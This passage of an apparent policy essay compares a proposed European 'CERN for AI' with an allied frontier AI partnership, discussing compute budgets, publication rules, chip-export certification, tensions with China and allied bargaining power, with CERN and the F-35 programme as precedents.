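The European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The plan's three-year budget is about what Anthropic now spends on compute in one year, so it could pay for a serious laboratory but probably not one at the frontier. CERN was founded in 1954 and started up its first accelerator three years later. If the largest AI training runs keep using five times as much compute each year, they will use 125 times as much after three years, when an AI laboratory on the same schedule would open.

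CERN also faced no competition from companies, since none wanted to build a particle collider, but an AI laboratory would. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. Both rules would suit AI safety research well, because many developers could use the results, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. A CERN for AI therefore looks most useful as a centre for safety research and testing.

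The allied partnership has a better chance of building a frontier model. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or company. He would pair it with an agreement that let countries import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Allies would then have a good reason to join, but China would have a reason to regard the arrangement as containment, which is how The Cairo Review already expects it to see close ties between Washington and US labs. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, but by then they might be much harder to reach.

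Allies would also have to accept American leadership. Eight other countries helped pay to develop the F-35 fighter, but the United States kept control of the aircraft's core software and expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. Allies might get better terms on AI, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control an essential step in making AI chips. If those governments negotiated together, they could reasonably ask for a say in which models the partnership trains and when it should stop.
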